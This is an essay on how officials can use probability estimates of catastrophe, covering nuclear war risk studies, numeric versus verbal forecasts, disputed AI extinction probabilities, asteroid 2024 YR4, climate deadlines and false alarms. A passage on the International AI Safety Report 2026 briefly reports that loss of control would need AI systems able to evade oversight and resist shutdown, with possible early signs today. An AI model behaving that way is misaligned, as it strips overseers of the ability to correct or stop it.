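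In 2008 Martin Hellman proposed that leading scientific and engineering bodies estimate how often nuclear deterrence can be expected to fail. In *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2021), James Scouras traces a study that Congress ordered in 2019 to Hellman's proposal. Scouras, a former chief scientist of a Defense Department research office, sat on the study committee. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, ran the study and published an unclassified report in 2023. A second report, which drew on classified briefings, appeared in an expanded public version in 2024.

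Hellman wanted the National Academies committee to start by asking how great the risk is and what level of risk is acceptable. The committee answered neither question. Congress had asked it about methods and assumptions, and *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) explains that the committee did not estimate the risks itself.

Government analysts told the committee about a lot of work on narrow questions, such as threats, vulnerabilities and budgets, but the committee found few attempts to assess the overall risk of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism. It named two exceptions. The Department of Homeland Security models terrorist attacks with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, using probabilities and millions of scenarios. Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, assesses what it calls the risk of strategic deterrence failure.

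Strategic Command's tool is qualitative, unlike Hellman's annual probability. According to the National Academies, analysts prepare an assessment for each nuclear-armed adversary and update it daily to reflect diplomatic, economic and military conditions. The commander summarises the results every week for the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The President received a direct briefing at least twice, early in the crisis between Russia and Ukraine.

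A president has used an assessment of the risk of nuclear war, but it concerned particular adversaries during a crisis. The tool also excludes small conflicts, emerging technologies such as AI, and accidental or inadvertent launches. It therefore omits dangers like the Soviet false alarm of 1983, one of the two major crises that Graves counted.

The committee concluded that other agencies either did not know about the two assessments or dismissed them, but it did not say how many fell into each group. Wider circulation, which the committee recommended for Strategic Command's tool, would help agencies that had never heard of the tool but might not sway those that had already rejected it. The committee also saw nothing classified above "secret" and did not receive several important documents, including the classified Nuclear Posture Review, so it could have missed a fuller assessment.

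### A figure without a decision

The narrow analyses generally existed because an official had asked for them. Few officials had asked for an estimate of the overall risk, and the same lack of demand limits what the government knows about the consequences of a nuclear war. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency models blast, cratering and the ability of troops to keep fighting, but not the political, economic or social effects. Nobody had issued a requirement to model those effects, and the agency's modellers were waiting to see if someone would issue one.

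*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), the first report of a National Academies committee, says that an overall estimate of the risk "may have little or no policy relevance". The committee still saw value in working through the scenarios, because doing so could show officials which dangers to reduce first.

Hellman had given the committee a reason to disagree. He argued that an action that would be dangerous if the risk of nuclear war were 0.0001% a year might be highly desirable if the risk were 1%. Suppose that giving up launch on warning, the option of firing missiles before an incoming attack lands, would remove a tenth of the existing risk but add 0.01 percentage points a year by tempting an adversary to strike first. If the existing risk is 1%, the change removes 0.1 points and adds 0.01, so the overall risk falls. If it is 0.0001%, the change removes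 almost nothing and still adds 0.01 points, so the overall risk rises.

The two effects balance at an existing risk of 0.1% a year. Hellman's whole range, from 0.3% to 3%, is above that, so an official who accepted the range would not need to know whether the risk was 1% or 2%. But an annual probability does not show how a policy would change the risk, so the official would still need the other two numbers, which are even harder to find. The committee reports that experts disagree about whether more nuclear weapons or better missile defences raise or lower the risk.

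Officials also hold office for much less time than most estimates cover. The table shows what the same annual probability adds up to over different periods, assuming it stays constant.

| Annual probability | One four-year term | Two terms | A century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 63% |
| 2% | 7.8% | 14.9% | 87% |

A president might accept a 4% chance of nuclear war during one term to maintain deterrence. If 25 presidents in a row each accepted that risk for one term, war at some point would be more likely than not. Hellman told the committee that a risk might be acceptable over a decade but not over a century, and suggested that the acceptable level could fall over time.

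The evidence that terms of office affect whether officials use estimates is indirect. The National Academies committee considered scenarios over roughly ten years, and Strategic Command works from day to day. A case from Japan shows that an estimate expressed as a long return period can do little to prompt action. From 2007, tsunamis capable of causing a disaster at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant were estimated to occur about once in 1,000 years, which is about a 4% chance over a 40-year operating life. The committee partly blames the government and the plant's owner for failing to frame and communicate the risk properly before the 2011 accident, but it does not show that anyone ignored the risk because 1,000 years seemed far away.

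### Conflicting estimates and hidden methods

Even people with the same information and responsibility can judge a risk very differently. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers sat in the same meetings for days, and Hellman collects their views of the danger. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, later said they had not thought there was "any real risk of a nuclear exchange". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at one in 100. According to his speechwriter, Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even.

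The people best placed to estimate the risk gave numbers as far apart as almost zero and almost a half. Some of this gap may come from the wording, since "war" did not have to mean nuclear war. The advisers also lacked crucial facts. None of them knew that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion.

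Experts on nuclear terrorism disagree about whether the risk is rising or falling. Some thought it had fallen because security had improved and terrorist leaders had been defeated, while others thought new dangers outweighed these gains. An official who picks one estimate must explain why, and can expect opponents to quote another.

Officials may also be unable to explain an estimate in public. Strategic Command classifies the sources and some of the methods behind its assessment, so outside experts cannot check them. The committee thought the command could share its general method and let other experts review it. Publishing a method also exposes its weaknesses, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found with the Reactor Safety Study. The committee warned that analysts may be tempted to hide uncertainty from decision makers because a precise estimate can seem more trustworthy.

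### Words instead of numbers

Intelligence agencies have often avoided this problem by not giving numbers at all. According to a 2015 memorandum to analysts, the US Defense Intelligence Agency "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood. Numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend", according to a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) quotes both documents.

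Friedman and colleagues cite scholars who say vague words also appeal to analysts because they make criticism easier to deflect. An analyst who wrote "likely" can adjust its meaning after the event, which is harder to do with a percentage.

Estimates given in words can cause serious misunderstandings. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff described the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba as having a "fair" chance of success. According to an account quoted in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman 2018), General Gray, one of the officers involved, believed that people had misread "fair" and still regretted in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures. Better wording can help. Ho (2017) found that people understood phrases chosen from evidence about ordinary usage better than the official phrases of US and British intelligence.

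For catastrophes, though, the main problem is that a single phrase covers such a wide range of probabilities. The scale in the 2007 intelligence estimates has seven steps, from "remote" to "almost certainly". If the steps are equal, as Friedman and colleagues assume, "remote" covers everything from 0 to 14%. It would describe an annual risk of nuclear war of 0.0001%, Hellman's estimate of 1%, or the 10% he rejected as far too high. An official who reads only the word cannot tell whether to expect a war within a decade or in a million years.

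### What officials did with numbers

Friedman and colleagues tested two fears behind the preference for expressing probabilities in words rather than numbers. One is that numbers make guesses look scientific and so encourage officials to act rashly. The other is that analysts judge probabilities less well when they use numbers.

The researchers surveyed 407 people on two advanced military education programmes in August 2015. Most were senior US officers, and the rest were foreign officers and civilians from US government agencies. The main group of 208 read invented scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local security forces. The researchers randomly chose whether each person saw the chances as words or as percentages. Each person then rated how strongly they supported acting and waiting for more information, on separate seven-point scales. The other 199 read only one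 version of the hostage scenario.

In the main group, percentages lowered average support for acting by 0.10 points, which is not statistically significant. Support fell significantly in only one of nine combinations of scenario and outlook, the middling version of the hostage rescue, and one result in nine could easily be chance. But in the second group, which read that same version, support fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with percentages, and willingness to wait rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Both changes are about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect.

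The paper's abstract states that decision makers given numbers are less willing to support risky actions. For officials, the evidence clearly supports this only in the hostage scenario. The effect holds more widely among 1,458 members of the public who took the same survey online, and their support fell by 0.45 points on average.

Simple multiplication may explain the result. The chance that the hostages were at the suspected site was given as either "likely" or 65%, and the chance that soldiers could rescue them if they were there as either "very likely" or 80%. Readers given the percentages could multiply them to get 52%, close to a coin flip, which readers given only the phrases could not do. Friedman and colleagues do not test this explanation, and they leave open whether the caution reflects better thinking or a dislike of acting on numbers.

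Neither group became more eager to act, so the experiment did not support the fear of rashness. But it does not show how an official would respond to "2% a year", because the scenarios involved mostly large probabilities and a pending decision.

The worry about analysts was better founded. The main group also estimated probabilities for 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some used percentages and others used the seven phrases. Friedman and colleagues put the answers on a common scale and calculated Brier scores, which square the gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. People who used percentages did about 14% worse, mainly because they chose more extreme probabilities. Under other scoring methods, they did 6% to 17% worse. Among the better half of the forecasters, those who used percentages and those who used phrases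 did not differ significantly.

Later research suggests that training can reduce overconfidence. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments. Yet Friedman writes that most national security bureaucracies do not systematically collect the data they would need to find and correct such biases. If an agency never checks its analysts' probabilities against what happened, officials have little basis for knowing whose estimates to trust.

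A percentage also doesn't show how well founded a judgment is. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) distinguish the probability that a statement is true from the confidence analysts have in their conclusion. An official therefore has good reason to treat Hellman's 1% estimate for nuclear war differently from the 1% chance of a 100-year flood.

### The case against AI extinction probabilities

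In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most thorough case for setting such numbers aside. They accept forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but worry that governments might restrict people's freedom because of a forecast, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly.

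Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A minister who bases a policy on a probability must therefore be able to explain that probability to the people the policy burdens, and the forecaster must first explain it to the minister. Narayanan and Kapoor then consider three ways of justifying a probability and argue that each fails for extinction caused by AI.

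A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past events, as car insurers do. An insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on which accident records it uses, which is tolerable. For AI, forecasters have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

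A forecaster can also reason from a theory. Astronomers have never recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact it would take to darken the skies and ruin harvests. No comparable theory connects progress in AI to extinction, because the unknowns include what companies and governments will do.

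The remaining estimates rest on personal judgment, and they conflict. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so low that it was hard to tell from zero on a graph. These estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, even though the participants spent months trying to persuade one another.

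Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show which forecasters to believe. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be confident of seeing that forecaster score worse under a common scoring rule. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

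This step is weaker than it looks. The enormous number arises partly because the forecasters answer different questions, most of which are not about rare events. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated rare events, about three should happen, and if the 1% is right, the chance that none does is only about 5%. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore be enough to detect serious exaggeration. They could not show whether skill with ordinary rare events carries over to AI extinction, where Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the lack of similar events still applies.

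Officials suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment to a cause. In a cost-benefit calculation, even a 1% risk to billions of lives could justify stopping AI development altogether, so a government that takes the number literally may make a world-changing decision based on a guess.

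Officials may not take estimates of catastrophe literally. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom), the probability she gave to AI causing a catastrophe, was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. They say experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears, and they would rather not use the numbers.

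They advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They accept forecasts of less extreme outcomes, such as changes in employment, because forecasters can build a track record on those.

### What survives the replies

A government that refuses to use a numerical estimate still acts on a view of the risk. Scouras points out that the arguments for missile defence and for deep cuts in nuclear weapons both depend on a judgment that deterrence is unreliable, and that such judgments usually rest on intuition. The National Academies committee found that most officials likewise relied on their own judgment, informed by intelligence, or on a worst-case or most-likely scenario. These approaches also contain assumptions about probability, but nobody can challenge them because they aren't written down.

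Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgment themselves when they write that restrictions on AI are "likely to increase x-risk", meaning existential risk. One reader commented on their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. The reader thought governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk were high.

Disagreement between experts does not make the risk small either. Suppose an official thinks the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are equally likely to be right. The average is about 1.7%, and it would still be 1.5% if the lower figure were zero. For a decision that depends on expected losses, that much doubt about the higher estimate reduces the risk by half at most.

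Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a baseless estimate should be left out of the average, because otherwise anyone could shift policy by naming a frightening number. That is a good reason to demand evidence before giving an estimate weight, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. Their argument against restrictions depends on the rule that people who want to limit freedom must prove their case. Someone who thinks a government's first duty is to protect its citizens' lives could instead put the burden of proof on the companies that build the technology, and no forecast can settle which rule is right.

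Their case against the estimates is therefore much stronger than their case against restrictions. No published probability of extinction is reliable enough to justify a costly law by itself, and averaging many guesses in a survey does not change that. But officials can take the risk seriously without a precise probability. They can ask how high the risk would need to be for a policy to be worthwhile, as in the launch-on-warning example, and whether the evidence makes a risk that high credible.

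Another reader of the essay pointed out that it is especially hard to estimate how much a policy would change the risk from AI. Scientists can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody acts, but AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so they can sell them. If a p(doom) implicitly includes those efforts, a government cannot use it to work out what further efforts would achieve.

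### How the International AI Safety Report treats likelihood

Governments have a shared scientific assessment of AI that largely avoids this dispute. The countries at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain commissioned a series of reports, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content. Their advisory panel included nominees of 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries).

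The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the disagreement about loss of control over AI without settling it. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, some experts consider such an outcome implausible, while others consider it likely enough to matter. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary by lawyers, says that for this to happen, AI systems would have to be able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. Current systems may already show early signs of these abilities.

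The report's purpose helps explain why it gives no single probability. It is meant to summarise the evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) notes. A single probability would have meant taking a side on a question that divides the field, and readers might have mistaken it for a consensus. Describing the abilities that AI would need also gives governments something to test for, which a p(doom) does not.

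"Sufficiently likely", like Paul Christiano's "high risk", does not specify a probability, so a minister who wants to weigh loss of control against a pandemic learns that experts disagree, but not by how much. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) does at least list the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a separate research priority.

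## What happens when the estimate changes or the date passes

An official who adopts an estimate of catastrophe may later have to explain why the number has changed, or why the catastrophe has not happened. Forecasters may honestly revise an estimate because they have better evidence, as Daniel Kokotajlo's group did when it moved its AI dates later and then earlier again. The danger itself may also have changed, sometimes because people acted on the warning. A reader who sees only the old and new numbers can't tell these cases apart, and may conclude that the experts were guessing.

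### What quiet years show

If the annual probability of nuclear war is 2%, the chance of getting through 20 years without one is 67%. At 1% a year, it is 82%. Someone who gave either estimate in 2006 should have expected to reach 2026 without a nuclear war, so the fact that none occurred doesn't show whether the estimate was right.

Quiet years are stronger evidence against high annual estimates, such as the 10% that Martin Hellman rejected, than they are for 1% over 2%. Someone who first thought 1% and 2% equally likely would favour 1% by about 55 to 45 after 20 quiet years. It would take almost 300 quiet years to favour it by 20 to 1.

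A newspaper that declared David Gross wrong in 2061, when his 35 years run out, would be treating a median as a deadline.

Extinction raises a further problem, because anyone looking back at the record belongs to a species that has survived, whatever the risk was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called this effect the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it can make people underestimate dangers that would have left no observers. Philosophers disagree about how much to adjust for it. The effect matters less for Gross's 2%, since many nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them.

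### The asteroid that might have hit in 2032

Asteroids are the only catastrophe whose official probability the public has watched rise and fall within weeks. On 27 December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, big enough to devastate a city. Three centres, run by NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and an Italian group, each calculated the chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The table gives NASA's figures, which come from its own updates and from *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review that a US Air Force colonel wrote while working at NASA.

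| Date | Chance of hitting Earth |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
| 29 January | 1.3% |
| Early February | 2.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

The asteroid's path did not change during these weeks. Astronomers began with a long, thin region where it might be on that day in 2032, and Earth was inside that region. Each night's observations made the region smaller. As long as Earth remained inside, it filled a larger share of the region, so the probability of impact rose. Once Earth was near or beyond the edge, the probability fell sharply. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and fall as a well understood pattern.

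Astronomers expected that the next observation would probably raise the estimate slightly, but might instead cut it to almost zero. This didn't justify raising the figure straight away, because the likely small rise and the less likely large fall cancel out. Today's figure therefore equals the average of the figures that could replace it, weighted by their likelihood. This also limits how likely an honest estimate is to climb to a given level. An estimate of 1.3% has at most a 42% chance of ever reaching 3.1% (1.3 divided by 3.1), and at most a 13% chance of reaching 10%.

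Officials told people how the estimate was likely to change. On 6 February, when its own estimate was 1.8%, ESA wrote that the number would probably rise and then fall if the asteroid behaved like earlier ones. The first official warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), came from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a UN-endorsed collaboration of observers and modellers. The warning said the probability could reach "a couple tens of percent" by April but would more likely drop back below 1%.

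### How the press read the rise

Journalists often asked why the number kept changing, according to Borzych, and some published explanations. CBS News quoted Richard Moissl, the head of ESA's planetary defence office, explaining that the probability was going up although nothing had truly changed. Scientific American compared the asteroid to a bullet flying towards a paper target. As the estimate of the bullet's path improves, the bull's-eye takes up more of the area the bullet might hit. Smithsonian Magazine quoted the planetary scientist Richard Binzel, who predicted that the number would "bounce around, even increase" before it reached zero.

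Headlines were less careful. One in the Express, "NASA doubles chance of asteroid hitting Earth", suggested that the danger had grown. Reports of a record probability were accurate but easy to misread. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) includes an earlier update in which the agency described 3.1% as the highest impact probability it had recorded for an object of that size or larger, which still meant a 97% chance of a miss. On the same day, ESA's figure was 2.8% and the Italian group's was 2.3%. ESA (2025) pointed out that its figure had only just passed the 2.7% that Apophis, a much larger asteroid, had briefly reached in 2004.

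In the worst distortion Borzych describes, an amateur scientist published a fairly accurate map of the strip of possible impact sites, a newspaper redrew the strip to cross several more countries, and smaller papers copied the mistake. He judges that most coverage was not sensational, but he is assessing, from inside NASA, a campaign that NASA helped to run. His judgment also concerns what journalists wrote, so it can't show what readers understood.

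### The Torino scale and the agreed thresholds

Astronomers also report the danger on the simpler Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would do. Asteroids reach level 1 two or three times a year, and they usually drop back to 0 after new observations. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction, and it merits the attention of the public and officials if the encounter is less than ten years away.

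2024 YR4 reached level 1 on the Torino scale on 29 December and level 3 on 27 January, the highest for any asteroid since Apophis, which reached 4. It stayed at 3 until 20 February. Someone who followed only the level would not have seen the estimated chance of impact rise from 1.2% to 3.1%, or worried about the rise, but would still have known when to pay attention.

Farnocchia (2025) explained how rare such a warning is in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, a set of slides for a meeting on 4 February. An asteroid of this size hits Earth about once in 5,000 years. If one in every hundred asteroids with a 1% probability of impact goes on to hit, such a warning should occur about once in 50 years. Farnocchia called this "a 1-in-50 year event", which a newspaper could easily misreport as the frequency of impacts rather than warnings.

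Space agencies had decided years earlier what probability was high enough to report, so officials did not have to debate whether 1.3% qualified. The agencies made that decision through the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which works alongside the warning network. The group's slides list three thresholds.

| Action | Agreed threshold | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Warn governments | Above 1%, larger than 10 metres | NASA notified US agencies on 28 January, IAWN notified the UN on 29 January, and the UN notified its members on 30 January |
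| Prepare on the ground | Above 10%, larger than 20 metres, within 20 years | Nothing, because the probability never reached 10% |
| Plan a space mission | Above 1%, larger than 50 metres, within 50 years | SMPAG discussed it on 5 February and decided to wait |

Crossing the first threshold triggered notices almost automatically. NASA's planetary defence office sent them on time, with the line "This is not an exercise", although a new US administration had taken office on 20 January and its officials did not know the procedure. It was the first time IAWN had issued such a warning outside an exercise.

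The third threshold required more judgement. The best estimate of the asteroid's size was above 50 metres, but the range was 40 to 90 metres. SMPAG's members reasoned that the best data would arrive before the asteroid faded from view in April or May, and that little time would be lost by waiting. In past exercises, planners had started work on missions at Torino level 1, which Borzych concludes was premature.

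On 24 February the network issued a closing notice as formal as its first. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave both the peak estimate of 3.1% and the new one of 0.004%, or one chance in 26,000. Few forecasters of war or AI risk publish a comparable notice when they lower an estimate, and no one has agreed in advance what a government should do if the estimated risk of nuclear war passes 1% a year.

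### The Moon

As the chance of hitting Earth fell sharply, the chance of hitting the Moon rose. NASA put it at 0.8% in mid-February 2025, 1.7% on 24 February and 4.3% in June. It rose because the Moon stayed inside the shrinking region of possible paths for longer than Earth did. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) reported that such an impact would statistically be the largest on the Moon in about 5,000 years. Debris from it could have threatened satellites.

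The asteroid was by then too faint for any telescope on the ground, but the James Webb Space Telescope found it again on 18 and 26 February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports the measurements. Its figures can be used to reproduce the rise and fall in the estimated chance of impact. Along one line through the region, the earlier best estimate put the asteroid at 269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. To hit the Moon, it had to be between 257,870 and 260,500 km. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of that is 4.2%, close to the published 4.3%.

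The next table keeps the best estimate where it was and shrinks only the uncertainty.

| Standard deviation | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 23,000 km | 4.2% |
| 10,000 km | 6.5% |
| 5,000 km | 3.2% |
| 2,000 km | 0.001% |

Better measurement alone would have raised the probability by half before it fell to effectively zero. Instead, the new observations cut the standard deviation to 720 km in one step and moved the best estimate to 280,610 km, which put an impact about 28 standard deviations away. On 5 March NASA (2026) ruled out an impact and explained that the change reflected better precision "rather than a shift in its orbital path".

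On 28 September 2026, almost seven months after the correction, the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 published *Earth is in the clear, but 'city killer' asteroid could still hit* (2026). The story's numbers had all once been right, but it still gave the 4.3% chance, citing CNN, and told readers that the Webb telescope would try to observe the asteroid before 2028.

### Twelve years to save the planet

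The best-known climate deadline, 2030, comes from *Global Warming of 1.5 °C*, a report that the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, published in October 2018. One of its main findings was that warming would likely (with at least a 66% chance) reach 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. Another was that, in models where warming was limited to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050.

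The UN climate panel gave 2030 as the early end of a range for crossing a temperature threshold and as a milestone for cutting emissions, not as the date of a catastrophe. The Guardian's headline, "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN", was still recognisably about the time available to act. By January 2019, the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was describing a generation who felt that the world would end in 12 years unless people dealt with climate change. She later said that nobody should have taken this literally.

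Myles Allen, one of the report's lead authors, objected to the slogan that spring because the IPCC had not said that disaster begins at 1.5 °C, and harm increases with every half degree. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) argues against climate deadlines more generally. If the date passes and life goes on, people may decide that the scientists raised a false alarm. If they believe the deadline, they may give up once it looks impossible to meet, or accept risky emergency measures such as reflecting sunlight away from Earth. The researchers wanted the IPCC to challenge the deadline in public.

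Defenders of climate deadlines can point out that warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so any temperature limit implies a fixed remaining budget. The IPCC estimated the budget for 1.5 °C at 420 billion tonnes for a two-thirds chance of staying within the limit and 580 billion for an even chance. At the emissions rate of the time, about 42 billion tonnes a year, those budgets would last about 10 and 14 years, so "12 years" was a reasonable summary. With a different measure of past temperatures, though, the panel's budgets were 570 and 770 billion tonnes, or about 14 and 18 years.

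Dates also let voters hold governments to account. In June 2019 the UK wrote net zero by 2050 into law, on advice that drew heavily on the IPCC report. A government can miss such a target without anyone having made a false prediction. The case for deadlines is strongest for targets like this, and it does not justify predicting a year in which the planet will be lost.

In 2021 the IPCC moved its central estimate for when warming would reach 1.5 °C to the early 2030s, about ten years earlier than the middle of its 2018 range. As with the asteroid, part of the change came from measurement. A new estimate of how much the world had already warmed accounted for roughly half of it. Then 2024 became the first calendar year above 1.5 °C. The panel's threshold refers to an average over decades, so one year did not cross it, but someone who had learned to think of 1.5 °C as the point where disaster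 would begin at once could reasonably have asked why nothing seemed to happen.

### An attack within a decade

In his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, the political scientist Graham Allison judged that "on the current path", a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States in the following decade was more likely than not. At a constant rate, a 50% chance over ten years means about 6.7% a year.

Other specialists gave lower but still alarming numbers. Experts surveyed by Senator Richard Lugar in 2005 put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at 29% on average. The political scientist John Mueller thought such fears absurd. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he listed some 20 obstacles that terrorists would have to overcome. With an even chance at each, they would succeed less than once in a million attempts. He multiplied the odds as if the obstacles were independent,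 but a group skilled enough to pass the first ten would probably have better than even odds at the eleventh.

No attack came by 2014, or in the years since. That counts against Allison's forecast, but only modestly, because he had put the odds only slightly above even. Suppose someone in 2004 gave equal credence to Allison's estimate of about 50% and Mueller's of near zero. After ten years without an attack, they should have lowered their credence in Allison's view to one third, and after 20 years to one fifth.

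Allison returned to the question in a 2018 article, *Nuclear Terrorism: Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?* Governments could plausibly have changed the odds, because they removed weapons-grade material from many countries, held four summits on nuclear security and killed much of al-Qaeda's leadership. His forecast applied only if the world stayed on its current path, and he could fairly say that it had not. But almost anyone whose warning doesn't come true could make the same defence. In his book, Allison had demanded three things: no loose weapons or material, no new capacity to make material, and no new nuclear states. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, so by his own standard governments only partly changed course.

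In 2008 a US commission that included Allison again used the words "more likely than not", but this time for a terrorist attack with any weapon of mass destruction, anywhere in the world, by the end of 2013. The commission thought a biological attack was more likely than a nuclear one. People who remember only the phrase could mistake the two warnings for one prediction that failed twice, or one whose deadline was conveniently extended.

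### Do false alarms cost later trust?

Researchers have learned most about false alarms from tornado warnings, because roughly three quarters of US tornado warnings are followed by no tornado. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes that struck places with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. This is the best evidence that false alarms can lead to deaths, although the researchers inferred the effect from casualties and did not observe anyone ignoring a warning.

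Survey results are less consistent. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. Yet people's beliefs about the local false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate, so they can't simply have been counting false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's actual rate and what people did. Those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Dow and Cutter (1998) studied South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 prompted evacuations there but came ashore elsewhere, and found that the false alarms had little influence on whether residents chose to leave.

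In a laboratory experiment that helps explain when trust suffers, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. People made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low, and reducing it slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. Someone told there is a 30% chance of frost has less reason to feel deceived by a warm night than someone told to expect ice.

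Revising a forecast seems to damage trust less than getting it wrong. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) showed people weather forecasts that changed from one day to the next, and found that inconsistency lowered trust but inaccuracy lowered it more. Forecasters who hide a change of mind to appear steady therefore risk a larger loss of trust to avoid a smaller one, at least with weather.

People can check catastrophe warnings less often than any of these. People in Oklahoma see both false alarms and tornadoes, so they can learn that tornado warnings are useful. But every past warning of human extinction will look like a false alarm to anyone still alive, even if it gave the right odds.

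## Ways to keep the assumptions attached to the figure

Forecasters can't control how people react when an estimate changes or a date passes, but they can choose the statistic and the wording, approve the press release, and decide whether to correct mistakes. Randomised trials support some of the measures they can take, while others have little support beyond common sense.

### A chance over a stated period

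Most of the confusion about David Gross's estimate began when he turned 2% a year into a number of years. He could have said there is about an 18% chance of a nuclear war in the next ten years. Readers would be less likely to mistake that for an average wait or a deadline.

Forecasters can also give the chance of an event over a stated period when it has no median date. The earlier example, in which the annual risk starts at 2% and shrinks, has no median date, but the chance of the event within ten years is 15%.

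Such chances are also easier to combine. Someone who trusts two experts equally can correctly average their chances for the same period, but not their median times. If one expert puts the annual probability at 0.2% and the other at 2%, averaging their medians gives 190 years, more than twice the correct figure of about 90.

Somebody has to choose the period that an estimate covers, and a longer one makes the same risk look worse. A sensible choice is the time over which the audience can act, such as a minister's term of office. Giving the risk over both a short and a long period makes it harder to pick one that suits an argument.

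### How doctors answer "how long?"

Some people will still ask for a time. Cancer specialists often face this question and have tested a way of answering it. Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, asked oncologists in Sydney to estimate how long 90%, 50% and 10% of people similar to each patient would live. They obtained estimates for 102 people with incurable cancer and followed these patients for a median of 35 months.

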